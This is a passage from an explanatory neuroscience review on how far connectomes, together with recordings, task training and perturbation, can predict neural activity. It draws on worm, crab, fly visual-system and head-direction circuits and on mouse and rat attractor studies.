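The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, using 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobsters. All 15 were within the lobsters' range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and nearly every synapse ranged from absent to as strong as the model allowed. Most synapses varied this widely even among 633 circuits that differed from one chosen circuit by less than 10% on every measurement.

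Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that many different internal settings produce the same activity or behaviour. The settings are therefore not identifiable, in the statistical sense, from a recording of the rhythm, however good the recording is. But the rhythm does provide some information about the synapse from LP to PY, which had to be weak in almost all the circuits that passed the stricter test and is also weak in real animals.

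Conversely, Prinz and colleagues found that circuits with identical synapses, including their strengths, produced very different rhythms if their neurons had different ion channels. This is a more direct problem for anyone who has only a connectome. In one circuit, LP fired continuously while the other two neurons were silent. In another, PY burst only on every second cycle.

The simulations show only that an animal could function with very different settings. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to challenge the idea that real animals vary as much as the simulations allow. But Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the density of a channel in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals, so at least some of the variation is real.

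More recent work suggests that the properties of the neurons matter more to this rhythm than the strengths of the synapses. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models that produced similar rhythms with different settings. They randomly changed either the 27 values that describe the ion channels or the 7 that describe the synapses, by up to the same percentage. In all 100 models, changing the channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synapses. A connectome does not record these channels, though this may matter less in circuits whose neurons do not generate their own rhythms.

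Animals make use of this dependence on unit properties. Neuromodulators are substances that change how neurons respond and how strong their synapses are, and applying different ones to the stomach circuit produces many rhythms from the same wiring. In effect, a neuromodulator moves the circuit from one of the settings in Prinz and colleagues' collection to another. Someone with a perfect connectome would therefore also need to know which neuromodulators are present to predict the rhythm.

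Changing conditions can also help researchers tell circuit settings apart, because settings that produce the same activity in one condition may not in another. Prinz and colleagues note that fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to behave correctly under each neuromodulator. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a similar example, in which injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons shifts their timing, and the shift reveals how strongly they are connected.

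### Worm models that combine wiring with recordings

The 2023 predictions failed when nearly all the numbers came from anatomy, genes and common assumptions. A later study by Andrew Leifer, who led the work on the atlas, and his colleagues kept the worm's wiring but took the numbers from recordings. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that is simple in form:

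activity at the next moment = W × activity now + stimulation + noise

W is a table of how strongly each neuron drives each other neuron. An entry can be nonzero only if the connectome contains a connection between the two neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A connects to B with strength 0.5, B connects to C with strength 0.4, and A has no connection to C. If someone raises A's activity by 1, B rises by 0.5 a moment later and C by 0.2 a moment after that. So the model can predict that C will respond to A without a direct connection from A to C.

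The team fitted the model to part of the stimulation data and tested it on worms left out of the fit. How reproducible the responses are roughly limits how well any model can predict them, and this model reached 92% of that limit. It did much worse with a scrambled connectome that had the same number of connections. Allowing connections beyond the real ones did not improve its predictions.

This is a large improvement on an R² below zero, and Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". But the model could score well even if it sends signals along the wrong routes. If RID affects a neuron through neuropeptides, the fitting procedure may reproduce the response by strengthening a chain of synapses from RID to that neuron. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the study, says wireless signalling may still be very important for individual connections. He adds that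 variability between animals may hide some of it, since the model only has to predict what is consistent from worm to worm. Hannes Buelow, who was not involved, suggests checking the model on a part of the worm whose pathways are already fairly well understood, such as its sensory system.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) describes a model meant to be small enough to analyse, with 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The connectome determines which neurons connect and how strong the gap junctions are, while the strengths and signs of the chemical synapses come from fits to 22 recordings of whole-brain activity. The model reproduces the seemingly random switches between forward and backward movement, and the way neurons for the same direction become active together. It also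 matches finer statistics of the recorded activity.

However, the model needs input from another 112 neurons, whose activity Morrison and Young took from recordings. They left out the 15 neurons' effect on those 112, and excluded PVC, a pair of neurons strongly linked to locomotion, because it was missing from the recordings. They also describe a more ambitious model, BAAIWorm, whose simulated nervous system moves a simulated body realistically towards an attractive target. Its developers used machine learning to set many of its parameters and concentrated on forward movement.

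By contrast, Sar and colleagues stimulated neurons in a simulation they had not fitted to recordings, and grouped together those that responded alike. The neurons for forward and backward movement mostly ended up in separate groups, while those for sensing chemicals or touch were spread over several. Gap junctions strongly influenced the grouping. These results are useful hypotheses, but Randi and colleagues' predictions came from a broadly similar simulation, so I would not rely on Sar and colleagues' groupings until someone has tested them in worms.

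### Necessary but not sufficient

Few defenders of connectomes claimed that wiring alone would be enough to understand a nervous system. Varshney and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it might not be sufficient but was probably necessary. The *Master Reference List* of OpenWorm, a project that simulates the worm, summarizes a 2013 article by Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder in nearly the same words.

The best evidence for their position is that the scrambled connectome did worse than the real one. If the wiring carried no information about how signals travel, the two should have done equally well. Knowing the wiring also makes a model much easier to fit. The main network's 279 neurons form 77,562 ordered pairs, and by Sar and colleagues' counts, at most about 3,200 of these have a chemical synapse or gap junction. A modeller who trusts the connectome can therefore set over 95% of the possible connections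 to zero before looking at any recordings.

Knowing the wiring is not necessary for every purpose. Randi and colleagues predicted spontaneous activity best from measured responses, without using any wiring data. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (Toyoshima, Sato and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier studies that predicted a worm's behaviour from its brain activity, which requires only recordings paired with behaviour. Changing behaviour does not always require a simulation of the network either. When Randi and colleagues shone light on worms with light-sensitive AVA neurons, the worms reversed more often, as expected from what was already known about AVA.

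The case for needing the wiring is stronger when the aim is to explain how a signal travels from one neuron to another. The measured responses show that stimulating one neuron affects another, but not which neurons lie in between. A connectome narrows down the possible routes, and stimulation can then show which carry signals. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose combining the two in the fruit fly, using its connectome to reduce the data needed to estimate how strongly neurons affect one another.

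## A fly visual system predicted from its wiring and its task

The worm models that predicted signals well used connection strengths taken from recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to model part of a fruit fly's visual system without recordings. They started from its wiring and found values for the unknown unit properties by training the network to detect motion.

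They reasoned that neither the wiring nor the task alone is enough to predict the system's activity. Networks with very different wiring can perform the same task, and circuits with the same wiring can behave differently, as the crab's stomach circuit does. But far fewer networks both have the fly's wiring and detect motion well than meet only one of those conditions. Neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, so the team could check its predictions against earlier findings, one cell type at a time.

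### From two billion unknowns to 734

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal grid. Behind each facet is a column of neurons in the optic lobe, the part of the brain that first processes what the eye sees. Many cell types appear exactly once per column. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together the local wiring from 1,801 reconstructed neurons and assumed that the same pattern repeats across the eye. Their model has 721 columns, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, most of them copied from the much smaller sample.

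Each model neuron follows a simple rule:

time constant × rate of change of voltage = resting voltage − voltage + input from other neurons + light

The time constant sets how quickly the neuron responds, and only photoreceptors receive light. The input from one neuron to another is:

input = scale factor × sign × number of synapses × sender's voltage (or zero if that voltage is negative)

All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. All connections from one type to another share a sign and a scale factor, which is the strength of a single synapse. So ten synapses from a neuron of type Mi1 onto one of type T4 are twice as strong as five. Five synapses from type Tm3 onto the same T4 neuron could be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1, and training determines which.

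Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many numbers they would have to estimate as they added each assumption:

| Assumption added | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron can connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of one type share their properties, and the wiring repeats in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Neurons connect only to others within five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | about 55,000 |
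| Synapse counts fix the relative strengths within each type-to-type connection | 734 |

The 734 numbers are 604 scale factors, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. There are 65 rather than 64 because the team modelled two parts of one very large cell type separately. The repetition across the eye gives the biggest reduction in unknowns, by a factor of about 720. Knowing about this repetition is knowledge of architecture, and it doesn't require a map of every synapse. The detailed wiring then reduces the remaining unknowns by a factor of about 500.

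The connectome did not show which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, so the team inferred most of these signs from gene expression, as Randi and colleagues did for the worm. They treated cells that release acetylcholine as excitatory and cells that release GABA, glutamate or histamine as inhibitory, with a few exceptions based on the receptors of the receiving cell. For a minority of cell types, nobody had data on the transmitter, so they guessed. In their abstract, they describe the predictions as based on measurements of "only the connectivity", which leaves out the prior knowledge they used to assign the signs.

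### Training the network to detect motion

The training task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film whose true motion is known at every point. They converted each frame to grey values at 721 points and fed these to the model's photoreceptors. A small decoder network then estimated the optic flow from the activity of 34 of the cell types.

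The decoder received the fly network's activity at only one moment at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with an earlier one, so the network had to make that comparison itself. Training repeatedly adjusted the 734 numbers and the decoder's weights to reduce the error, without using any recorded neural activity.

Here, knowledge of the task replaces measurements that nobody can yet make for every neuron. The approach assumes the real circuit is good at something close to the chosen task, so settings that make the model good at that task are likely to resemble the fly's. This assumption is reasonable for these motion pathways, but someone has to know what the circuit is for. The model was also trained for only one of the purposes that fly vision serves.

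The team trained 50 models with the same wiring. The models reached similar accuracy with different settings, and most comparisons with real flies use the ten most accurate models.

### Comparison with 26 earlier studies

Many visual neurons respond more strongly either when the light gets brighter (ON cells) or when it gets dimmer (OFF cells). Experimenters had established this preference for 32 of the cell types. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the most accurate model was right for 30, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

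The harder test was direction selectivity, a cell's tendency to respond more to motion in one direction than in others. The best-known direction-selective cells in the fly are T4, which responds to moving bright edges, and T5, which responds to moving dark ones. Each has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The models correctly predicted these properties, and also that the nine main cell types providing input to T4 and T5 are not direction-selective, so the selectivity emerged at the right stage of the circuit.

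A cell needs asymmetric input from several columns to detect direction, but this wiring alone is not enough to predict which cell types do. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types have such input, and the models predicted direction selectivity in only 12 of them.

The trained models also suggest how the circuit detects motion. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from above, mainly from a cell type called Mi4. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so when the edge reaches the centre, the inhibition cancels the excitation. Experimenters had already found this mechanism in real flies. The models also make the less familiar prediction that T4 cells with the same preferred direction strengthen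 one another's responses when a large part of the scene moves together.

Some predictions were wrong. In the best group of models, for example, the cell type Tm4 responded to a brief flash with a rise in voltage, but in real flies its voltage falls. The scoring was also fairly generous, because the team compared how T4 and T5 respond to different directions at six speeds and kept the speed that matched best. Most of the tests concern what a cell prefers, whereas Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of each response in the worm. The fly model's success therefore doesn't mean it would have passed the test that the worm simulation failed.

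### What each kind of knowledge contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues also built models that lacked some of this knowledge. One set had the full wiring and the signs but was not trained on the task, so its unit properties and synapse strengths were random. These models still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity and preferred direction poorly.

So training contributed little to the score of 32 out of 32. The score probably comes mostly from the signs, since the models' contrast predictions were accurate whenever the signs were included. Light excites the photoreceptors, which mostly inhibit the next cells, and each further inhibitory step reverses the preference. Whether a cell prefers light or dark may depend largely on whether the number of inhibitory steps is odd or even. Direction selectivity also depends on how quickly neurons respond,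 which the models had to learn from the task.

Training could not make up for missing wiring details either. Models given only which cell types connect, without the connections' signs, the synapse counts or the individual cells involved, predicted activity poorly. Specifying which individual cells connect, even without synapse counts, was enough to predict that T4 and T5 are direction-selective, but not which direction each subtype prefers.

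The models' predictions also depended on distinguishing cell types. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not make the predictions worse. But when the team put all 37 excitatory types into one group, all 22 inhibitory types into a second and the 4 mixed types into a third, the predictions were about as bad as those from random settings.

The approach may work better for the fly than for some other networks because each fly neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network's wiring as a known connectome and trained a second network with the same connections and signs on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation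 of 0.85. At 80%, the median was 0.38, because there were many more connection strengths to fit and more ways to solve the task.

They then gave the new networks an estimate of each connection's strength that could be wrong by up to half. The median correlation rose above 0.9 at every density. In the fly model, synapse counts provide some of this information. They give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, but not the absolute strengths.

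### Several solutions to the same task

Even with the fly's wiring and a shared task, the 50 models did not all make the same predictions. T4c, a cell subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in one group of models (average error on the training task 5.297), downward motion in another (5.316) and neither direction in a third (5.357). The group that matched real flies had the lowest error, but it was only 0.4% below that of the group with the opposite preference, so task error is weak evidence of whether a model gets this cell right.

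The groups of models with opposite preferences also differed in two of the cells that inhibit T4. In one group, Mi4 was an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell, as in real flies, and in the other they were swapped. An experimenter could therefore measure only T4c, discard the models that didn't match, and be left with models that also predicted Mi4 and Mi9 correctly.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of when such predictions work. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain with a known connectome, then trained a "student" network with the same connections but unknown unit properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. In an account of the same work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they report that the connectome is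 often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove this ambiguity.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Neurons A and B receive the same input, and an output neuron adds up their activity. The wiring is known, and both connections to the output neuron have strength 1. The task is to produce an output of 10 when the input is 1.

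| Possible solution | Activity of A | Activity of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

All three solutions perform the task perfectly, so training on the task cannot distinguish between them. If a recording shows that A's activity is 7, then B's must be 3, even though nobody has recorded B. This inference depends on knowing the wiring. If A's connection to the output could have any strength, we could not tell from the recording how much of the 10 comes from A, so B's activity would remain unknown.

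Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied the theory to several teachers, including two based on real fly connectomes. One was a circuit that controls movement in larvae, and the other was the adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. From a small number of recorded neurons, they could infer the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but the inference failed without the connectome.

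The minimum number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the neurons' combined activity. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of five patterns, researchers may not need to record many more neurons than they would in a network of 100 neurons with five patterns. The theory also estimates which neurons are most worth recording. These results are encouraging for larger brains, but the teachers were simulations in which every signal travelled along a connection that the student also had. A real brain also sends signals outside synapses, as the worm's does.

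Pospisil and colleagues proposed combining a connectome with stimulation, and tested the idea on a simulated fly brain with 121,327 neurons. They tried to estimate how strongly stimulating one neuron drives each of the others. Only about 0.01% of pairs of fly neurons form a synapse, and without the connectome most of the error came from effects wrongly attributed to unconnected pairs. Assuming from the start that effects between unconnected neurons are unlikely reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. This assumption helped even though the team had deliberately made the wiring map differ from the simulated brain.

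### Predicting what a cell does before anyone records it

Lappalainen and colleagues mostly tested their model on cells that others had already studied. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) instead chose cells whose responses no physiologist had reported. The optic lobe has more than 200 cell types of its own, and physiologists had recorded fewer than 20% of them.

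Seung chose Dm3, a group of three cell types whose branches point in three different directions. Their strongest input comes from Tm1, a cell type with one neuron for each facet of the eye. Each Tm1 neuron responds to a spot about one facet wide, so a map of which Tm1 neurons connect to a Dm3 cell should show which part of the image that cell responds to. A typical Dm3 cell receives strong input from three Tm1 neurons in a straight line. Averaged over hundreds of cells, the maps for the three types were ellipses about four times as long as wide, aligned with the three main axes of the eye's hexagonal grid of facets.

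Seung therefore predicts that Dm3 cells detect the orientation of lines or edges, with each type preferring a different orientation, and that they respond to dark stimuli. He makes similar predictions for three types of TmY cell that receive input from Dm3. Connections between Dm3 cells also mostly link different types. If these connections are inhibitory, as the evidence suggests, a cell that prefers one orientation would suppress cells that prefer others, which could make all of them more selective. Theorists proposed this arrangement for the visual cortex of mammals more than 50 years ago.

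These predictions required no training and no simulation of the whole circuit, but they did depend on other knowledge, including recordings of Tm1 and the assumption that a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs. Seung also knew from work on mammals that cells with elongated receptive fields tend to detect orientation, so he had a good idea of what he might find, as did the engineers who looked for adders in the 6502 chip.

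Seung expects the cell type TmY4 to prefer dark horizontal stimuli, while Lappalainen and colleagues' trained models suggest that it may respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction. Both could be partly right, since TmY4 also receives input from an ON cell type and a neuron can be sensitive to both orientation and motion. Recording TmY4's responses to bright and dark edges would help resolve the difference.

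Researchers can also predict the responses of some fly neurons without using the wiring. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes a network trained on the courtship behaviour of male flies. The researchers had silenced different types of visual neuron in the flies, and during training they switched off the matching unit in the network. When they recorded from five of these cell types in other experiments, the responses to artificial stimuli largely matched the predictions of the network, which had never had access to neural recordings. The behaviour of flies with silenced neurons provided the information that Lappalainen and colleagues got from wiring and a task.

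### Adding a body

At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, a team from the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that connects the fly's wiring to a simulated body. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), the researchers linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. Mason McGill, who had worked on the visual model, told the meeting that combining connectomes with machine learning could reveal how neurons influence one another.

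When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, showed activity that resembled recordings from living flies making similar movements. The researchers then activated the same neurons while the simulated fly was walking forwards, and it turned. Vazquez (2026), in *Crean una mosca virtual que camina y gira*, adds that they have not yet released the model or published a peer-reviewed paper, and that they expect some of the model's predictions to be wrong.

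The comparison with recorded neurons matters more than the realistic walking. An earlier virtual fly, described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, already walked and flew realistically, controlled by an artificial network trained to imitate real flies. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and trained an additional network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the researchers call the combination "biologically meaningless". The additional network had learned to produce walking from whatever activity it received.

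Anyone assessing the Janelia model will therefore want to know how much of its behaviour comes from the connectome and how much from training. One way to find out would be to replace the fly's wiring with a scrambled version, as researchers did for the worm.

Simulations of the nerve cord have also led to a specific proposal about how flies walk. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) activated descending neurons in a simulation based on nerve cord connectomes to see which ones produced rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. The strongest was DNg100, which was already known to trigger walking. The researchers then removed neurons from the simulation until only a minimal circuit that generates the rhythm remained. It has two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron, few enough for experimenters to silence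 each of them in a living fly.

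## A sense of direction found from wiring in flies and from activity in mice

Flies and mice both keep track of which way they are facing, even in darkness. In the fly, researchers can combine a connectome with recordings and stimulation. In the mouse, they have recordings but have not yet been able to measure how the relevant neurons connect, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*. The evidence from both animals points to a ring attractor, which theorists had proposed for mammals in the 1990s, before they had either kind of evidence.

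### How a ring attractor works

Some neurons fire most when the animal's head points in a particular direction, and different neurons prefer different directions. We can picture these neurons in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, regardless of where they sit in the brain. In a ring attractor, neighbours on this circle excite one another, and neurons far apart on it inhibit one another, usually through other cells. A group of neighbours can therefore keep itself active while silencing the rest. This leaves a single "bump" of activity, whose position represents the animal's heading. The network is called an attractor because it returns to such a pattern after a small disturbance.

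Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and Pisokas (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, analyse a version that is small enough to check by hand. It has eight neurons with preferred directions 45° apart. Their activity is measured from a baseline, so it can be negative. Each neuron's input is:

input = ¼ × sum over all eight neurons of (activity × cosine of the angle between the two preferred directions)

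If the insect faces 0°, the activity is:

| Preferred direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

For the neuron that prefers 0°, the cosines are the same eight numbers as the activities. Its input is therefore ¼ × (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 1, which equals its current activity. The other seven neurons also receive input equal to their current activity, so the pattern sustains itself without outside input. The connections don't favour 0°, so the bump can rest equally well at any other heading.

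The bump also has to move when the animal turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how a second population of neurons, which carries signals about turning, moves the bump in the fly. These neurons receive the bump from the compass neurons and send it back shifted to the left or right. During a turn, the neurons that shift it one way are more active than those that shift it the other way, so the bump moves in the direction of the more active group.

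### Moving the fly's compass with a laser

The fly's compass neurons happen to lie in order around a doughnut-shaped structure, so the bump is directly visible under a microscope. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, recorded these neurons in flies flying in a virtual-reality arena with their heads held still. A single bump followed the fly's heading relative to the scene. In darkness the bump persisted but mostly stopped following the fly's turns, perhaps because a tethered fly lacks some of the normal sensations of turning.

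From these recordings alone, the compass neurons could be copying the bump from another circuit. Kim and colleagues therefore used optogenetics to create an artificial bump where they chose. As it grew, the natural bump faded away. When they switched off the laser, the new bump settled at a normal size, then either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The gradual drift suggests that neighbouring neurons excite one another, because the bump should sometimes have jumped to a distant position if the most active neurons simply silenced all the others. The laser's lasting effect suggests that the compass neurons are part of the mechanism that produces the bump.

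Many different networks can behave like this, so Kim and colleagues compared two extreme versions. In the "local" model, excitation reaches only near neighbours and inhibition is equally strong everywhere else. In the "global" model, connections vary smoothly around the whole ring, like the cosines above. Both could explain a single bump that persists in darkness. But in the global model, making the bump jump to a more distant position requires a stronger push, while in the local model distance makes no difference.

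The researchers stimulated spots 90° or 180° apart and found no significant difference in the laser power needed. This result alone would be weak evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference. But the stimulation needed was also weaker than the global model predicted and close to what the local model predicted.

### What the fly connectome added

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) maps the roughly 3,000 neurons of the brain region that contains the compass. According to the paper, most earlier models of the region relied on untested assumptions about its connections. In the map, the compass neurons belong to a loop of connections that resembles the theorists' ring attractor.

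The map also showed details that theorists could not have worked out from the bump. Several types of inhibitory "ring neuron" bring information about visual landmarks, polarised light or wind to the compass neurons. Some types inhibit others, which may help the fly choose between conflicting cues. The neurons that carry turning signals connect to each compass neuron especially close to where its spikes probably start, so they may influence it more strongly. Hulse and colleagues present these proposed functions as hypotheses, and their map does not include gap junctions or neuropeptide signalling.

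Even with the connectome, researchers disagree about which cells provide the inhibition that keeps activity to a single bump. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares two classes of connectome-based model, one in which ring neurons provide this inhibition and one in which Δ7 neurons do.

### Finding the ring in mouse activity

In mice, researchers started from the activity. If they record 20 neurons, the activity at any moment is a list of 20 numbers, which they can treat as a point in a 20-dimensional space. Thousands of moments give a cloud of points. If the neurons together represent one angle, the cloud should form a closed loop, because turning through 360° brings the activity back to where it started.

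*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports such a loop in recordings from the head-direction system of mice, both awake and in REM sleep. Other researchers independently analysed recordings from the same experiment and used the loop to read the mouse's heading. They looked for loops by drawing a ball around every point and gradually enlarging the balls. The hole in the middle of a real loop stays open over a wide range of ball sizes, while holes that appear by chance soon fill in. They then fitted a closed curve through the points, labelled positions along it from 0° to 360°, and matched each moment's point to the nearest position on the curve.

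They did this without using the wiring or the measured head direction, yet the positions closely matched the measured direction once they had lined up the two scales. In one recording, position on the loop accounted for about 94% of the shared variation between neurons, compared with about 75% for the measured direction. The measured direction may have accounted for less because the mouse's own sense of direction was sometimes slightly wrong. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports a similar result in a related brain area, where neurons had the same preferred directions whether these were calculated from headings read from the loop or from real headings.

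The reading was less reliable than the best recording suggests. The typical error was below about 29° in only three of the seven mice, and the more detailed analyses used those three. The researchers also knew from earlier experiments that this area contains head-direction cells, although they included every neuron recorded there, whatever it responded to.

The sleep recordings are the most informative about the mechanism. During REM sleep the activity stayed on essentially the same loop, although the mouse was not turning its head or seeing anything. The activity wandered randomly around the loop, and when it strayed off, it tended to return, as expected of an attractor. It wandered 20 to 50 times more than in a matched model whose neurons fluctuated independently. The researchers think the extra movement comes from noise in the input that normally signals turns.

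In non-REM sleep, the activity formed a cone instead of a ring. Position around the cone still represented a direction, and distance from its tip reflected how active the neurons were overall.

### What the activity leaves open

The loop has no natural starting point or direction of travel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity is at 20°, 50° and 110° on the loop at three moments, and that someone sees the mouse facing east, or 90° clockwise from north, at the first. Two readings fit:

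| Moment | Position on loop | Heading if it is position + 70° | Heading if it is 110° − position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 90° (east) | 90° (east) |
| 2 | 50° | 120° | 60° |
| 3 | 110° | 180° (south) | 0° (north) |

Before anyone looked at the mouse, the constant could have been any angle (the ambiguity of rotation). The single sighting fixes the constant for each reading, but does not show whether the mouse turned right to face south or left to face north (the ambiguity of reflection). Watching one turn, including where it started, resolves both ambiguities, and the rest of the recording needs no labels. More recordings without labels would not resolve them, because a perfectly even ring looks the same after any rotation or reflection. Researchers can sometimes match less symmetrical representations without labelled data, however.

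The example also assumes that equal distances along the loop correspond to equal turns. This was roughly true in the mice, but the researchers could confirm it only by comparing the loop with measured headings. Finding a loop also isn't enough to tell what it represents, since the phase of a repeating movement would produce one too.

### A doughnut in grid cells

Grid cells, found near the hippocampus, fire at many places in a room, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells whose patterns share the same spacing and orientation form a module. When an animal walks far enough in certain directions, the pattern repeats and the module's activity returns to its starting state. Because this happens in two independent directions, the states should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

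Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found a torus in the activity of all six modules they recorded in three rats. The torus appeared when the rats explored an open box and when they ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the hexagonal pattern. It also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. Each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus. Between waking and REM sleep, for instance, the cells' places moved by about 32° on average, compared with 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells.

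This discovery relied more on prior knowledge than the one in mice. Grid cells made up only 8% to 26% of the cells in each recording, and Gardner and colleagues picked them out using maps of where the rat was when each cell fired. But the torus does not depend on the animal walking around a room. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed.

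### Different circuits with the same shape

A ring or torus in neural activity is not enough to identify the circuit that produces it. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* describes activity that forms a circle when an animal sees a stimulus rotated through many angles. That circle may simply reflect the stimulus, so the evidence from sleep counts for more than the shape does. Gardner and colleagues accept that a torus could come either from connections among grid cells or from inputs to those cells. They favour the first explanation because the torus persists in conditions that change how cells in the hippocampus fire together.

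The connections among grid cells may maintain torus-shaped activity without forming a torus themselves. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, simulated grid cells that learned their patterns from cells with information about location. They arranged the connections among the grid cells as a torus, a ring or an open line. All three arrangements usually produced activity in the shape of a torus. By a strict count of holes, the activity formed a torus in 82 of 100 simulations with the ring arrangement and 76 of 100 with the torus arrangement. When they removed the connections among the grid cells, the activity no longer formed a torus. It is unclear whether the simpler arrangements could also maintain torus-shaped activity in sleep, when information about location is missing.

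Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythms in the firing of real grid cells also play a key role in making the torus appear.

*The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020) modelled the circuit in the fruit fly and the desert locust from their anatomy. In the fly, each Δ7 neuron inhibits all the others, but in the locust it inhibits only the more distant ones. Both models worked as ring attractors, though the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's coped better with noise. Someone who saw only a bump of activity moving around a ring would not know which circuit had produced it, but they might find out by testing it with fast turns.

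A connectome also leaves some of these questions open. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* points out that grid cells might have similar connections to one another whether they generate their pattern or inherit it from other cells. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by disturbing the circuit, as Kim and colleagues did with a laser for the fly's compass. The mouse recordings support the ring attractor as an algorithm, but they do not show which connections implement it or whether those connections all lie within the recorded area.

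### Can single neurons reveal the algorithm?

Whittington and Dorrell think researchers can often learn more about an algorithm from single neurons than from the shape of population activity. A network can usually perform a task in many equivalent ways. For instance, it could mix two variables across two neurons, or give each variable its own neuron, without changing the shape of the activity or what the network computes. They argue that the need to limit energy use and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative rule out most of these alternatives.

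Suppose that variables x and y each range evenly from −1 to 1, independently of each other. If each neuron carries one variable, their rates can be:

neuron 1 = x + 1, neuron 2 = y + 1

The added 1 prevents negative rates, so the average rate is 1. If the neurons mix the variables, they need:

neuron 1 = 0.71 × (x + y) + 1.41, neuron 2 = 0.71 × (x − y) + 1.41

These rates vary by the same amount and carry the same information, but their average is 41% higher because x and y can both be extreme at once. A network that saves energy should therefore give each variable its own neuron. If rates could be negative, neither arrangement would need the added constant, and both would use the same amount of energy.

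The result also depends on which values of x and y occur together. If the two were never extreme at the same time, so that their sizes never added up to more than 1, the mixed neurons would need a constant of only 0.71 and would use less energy than the unmixed ones. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge this dependence. Because of it, a researcher has to know something about the animal's task and surroundings as well as its neurons.

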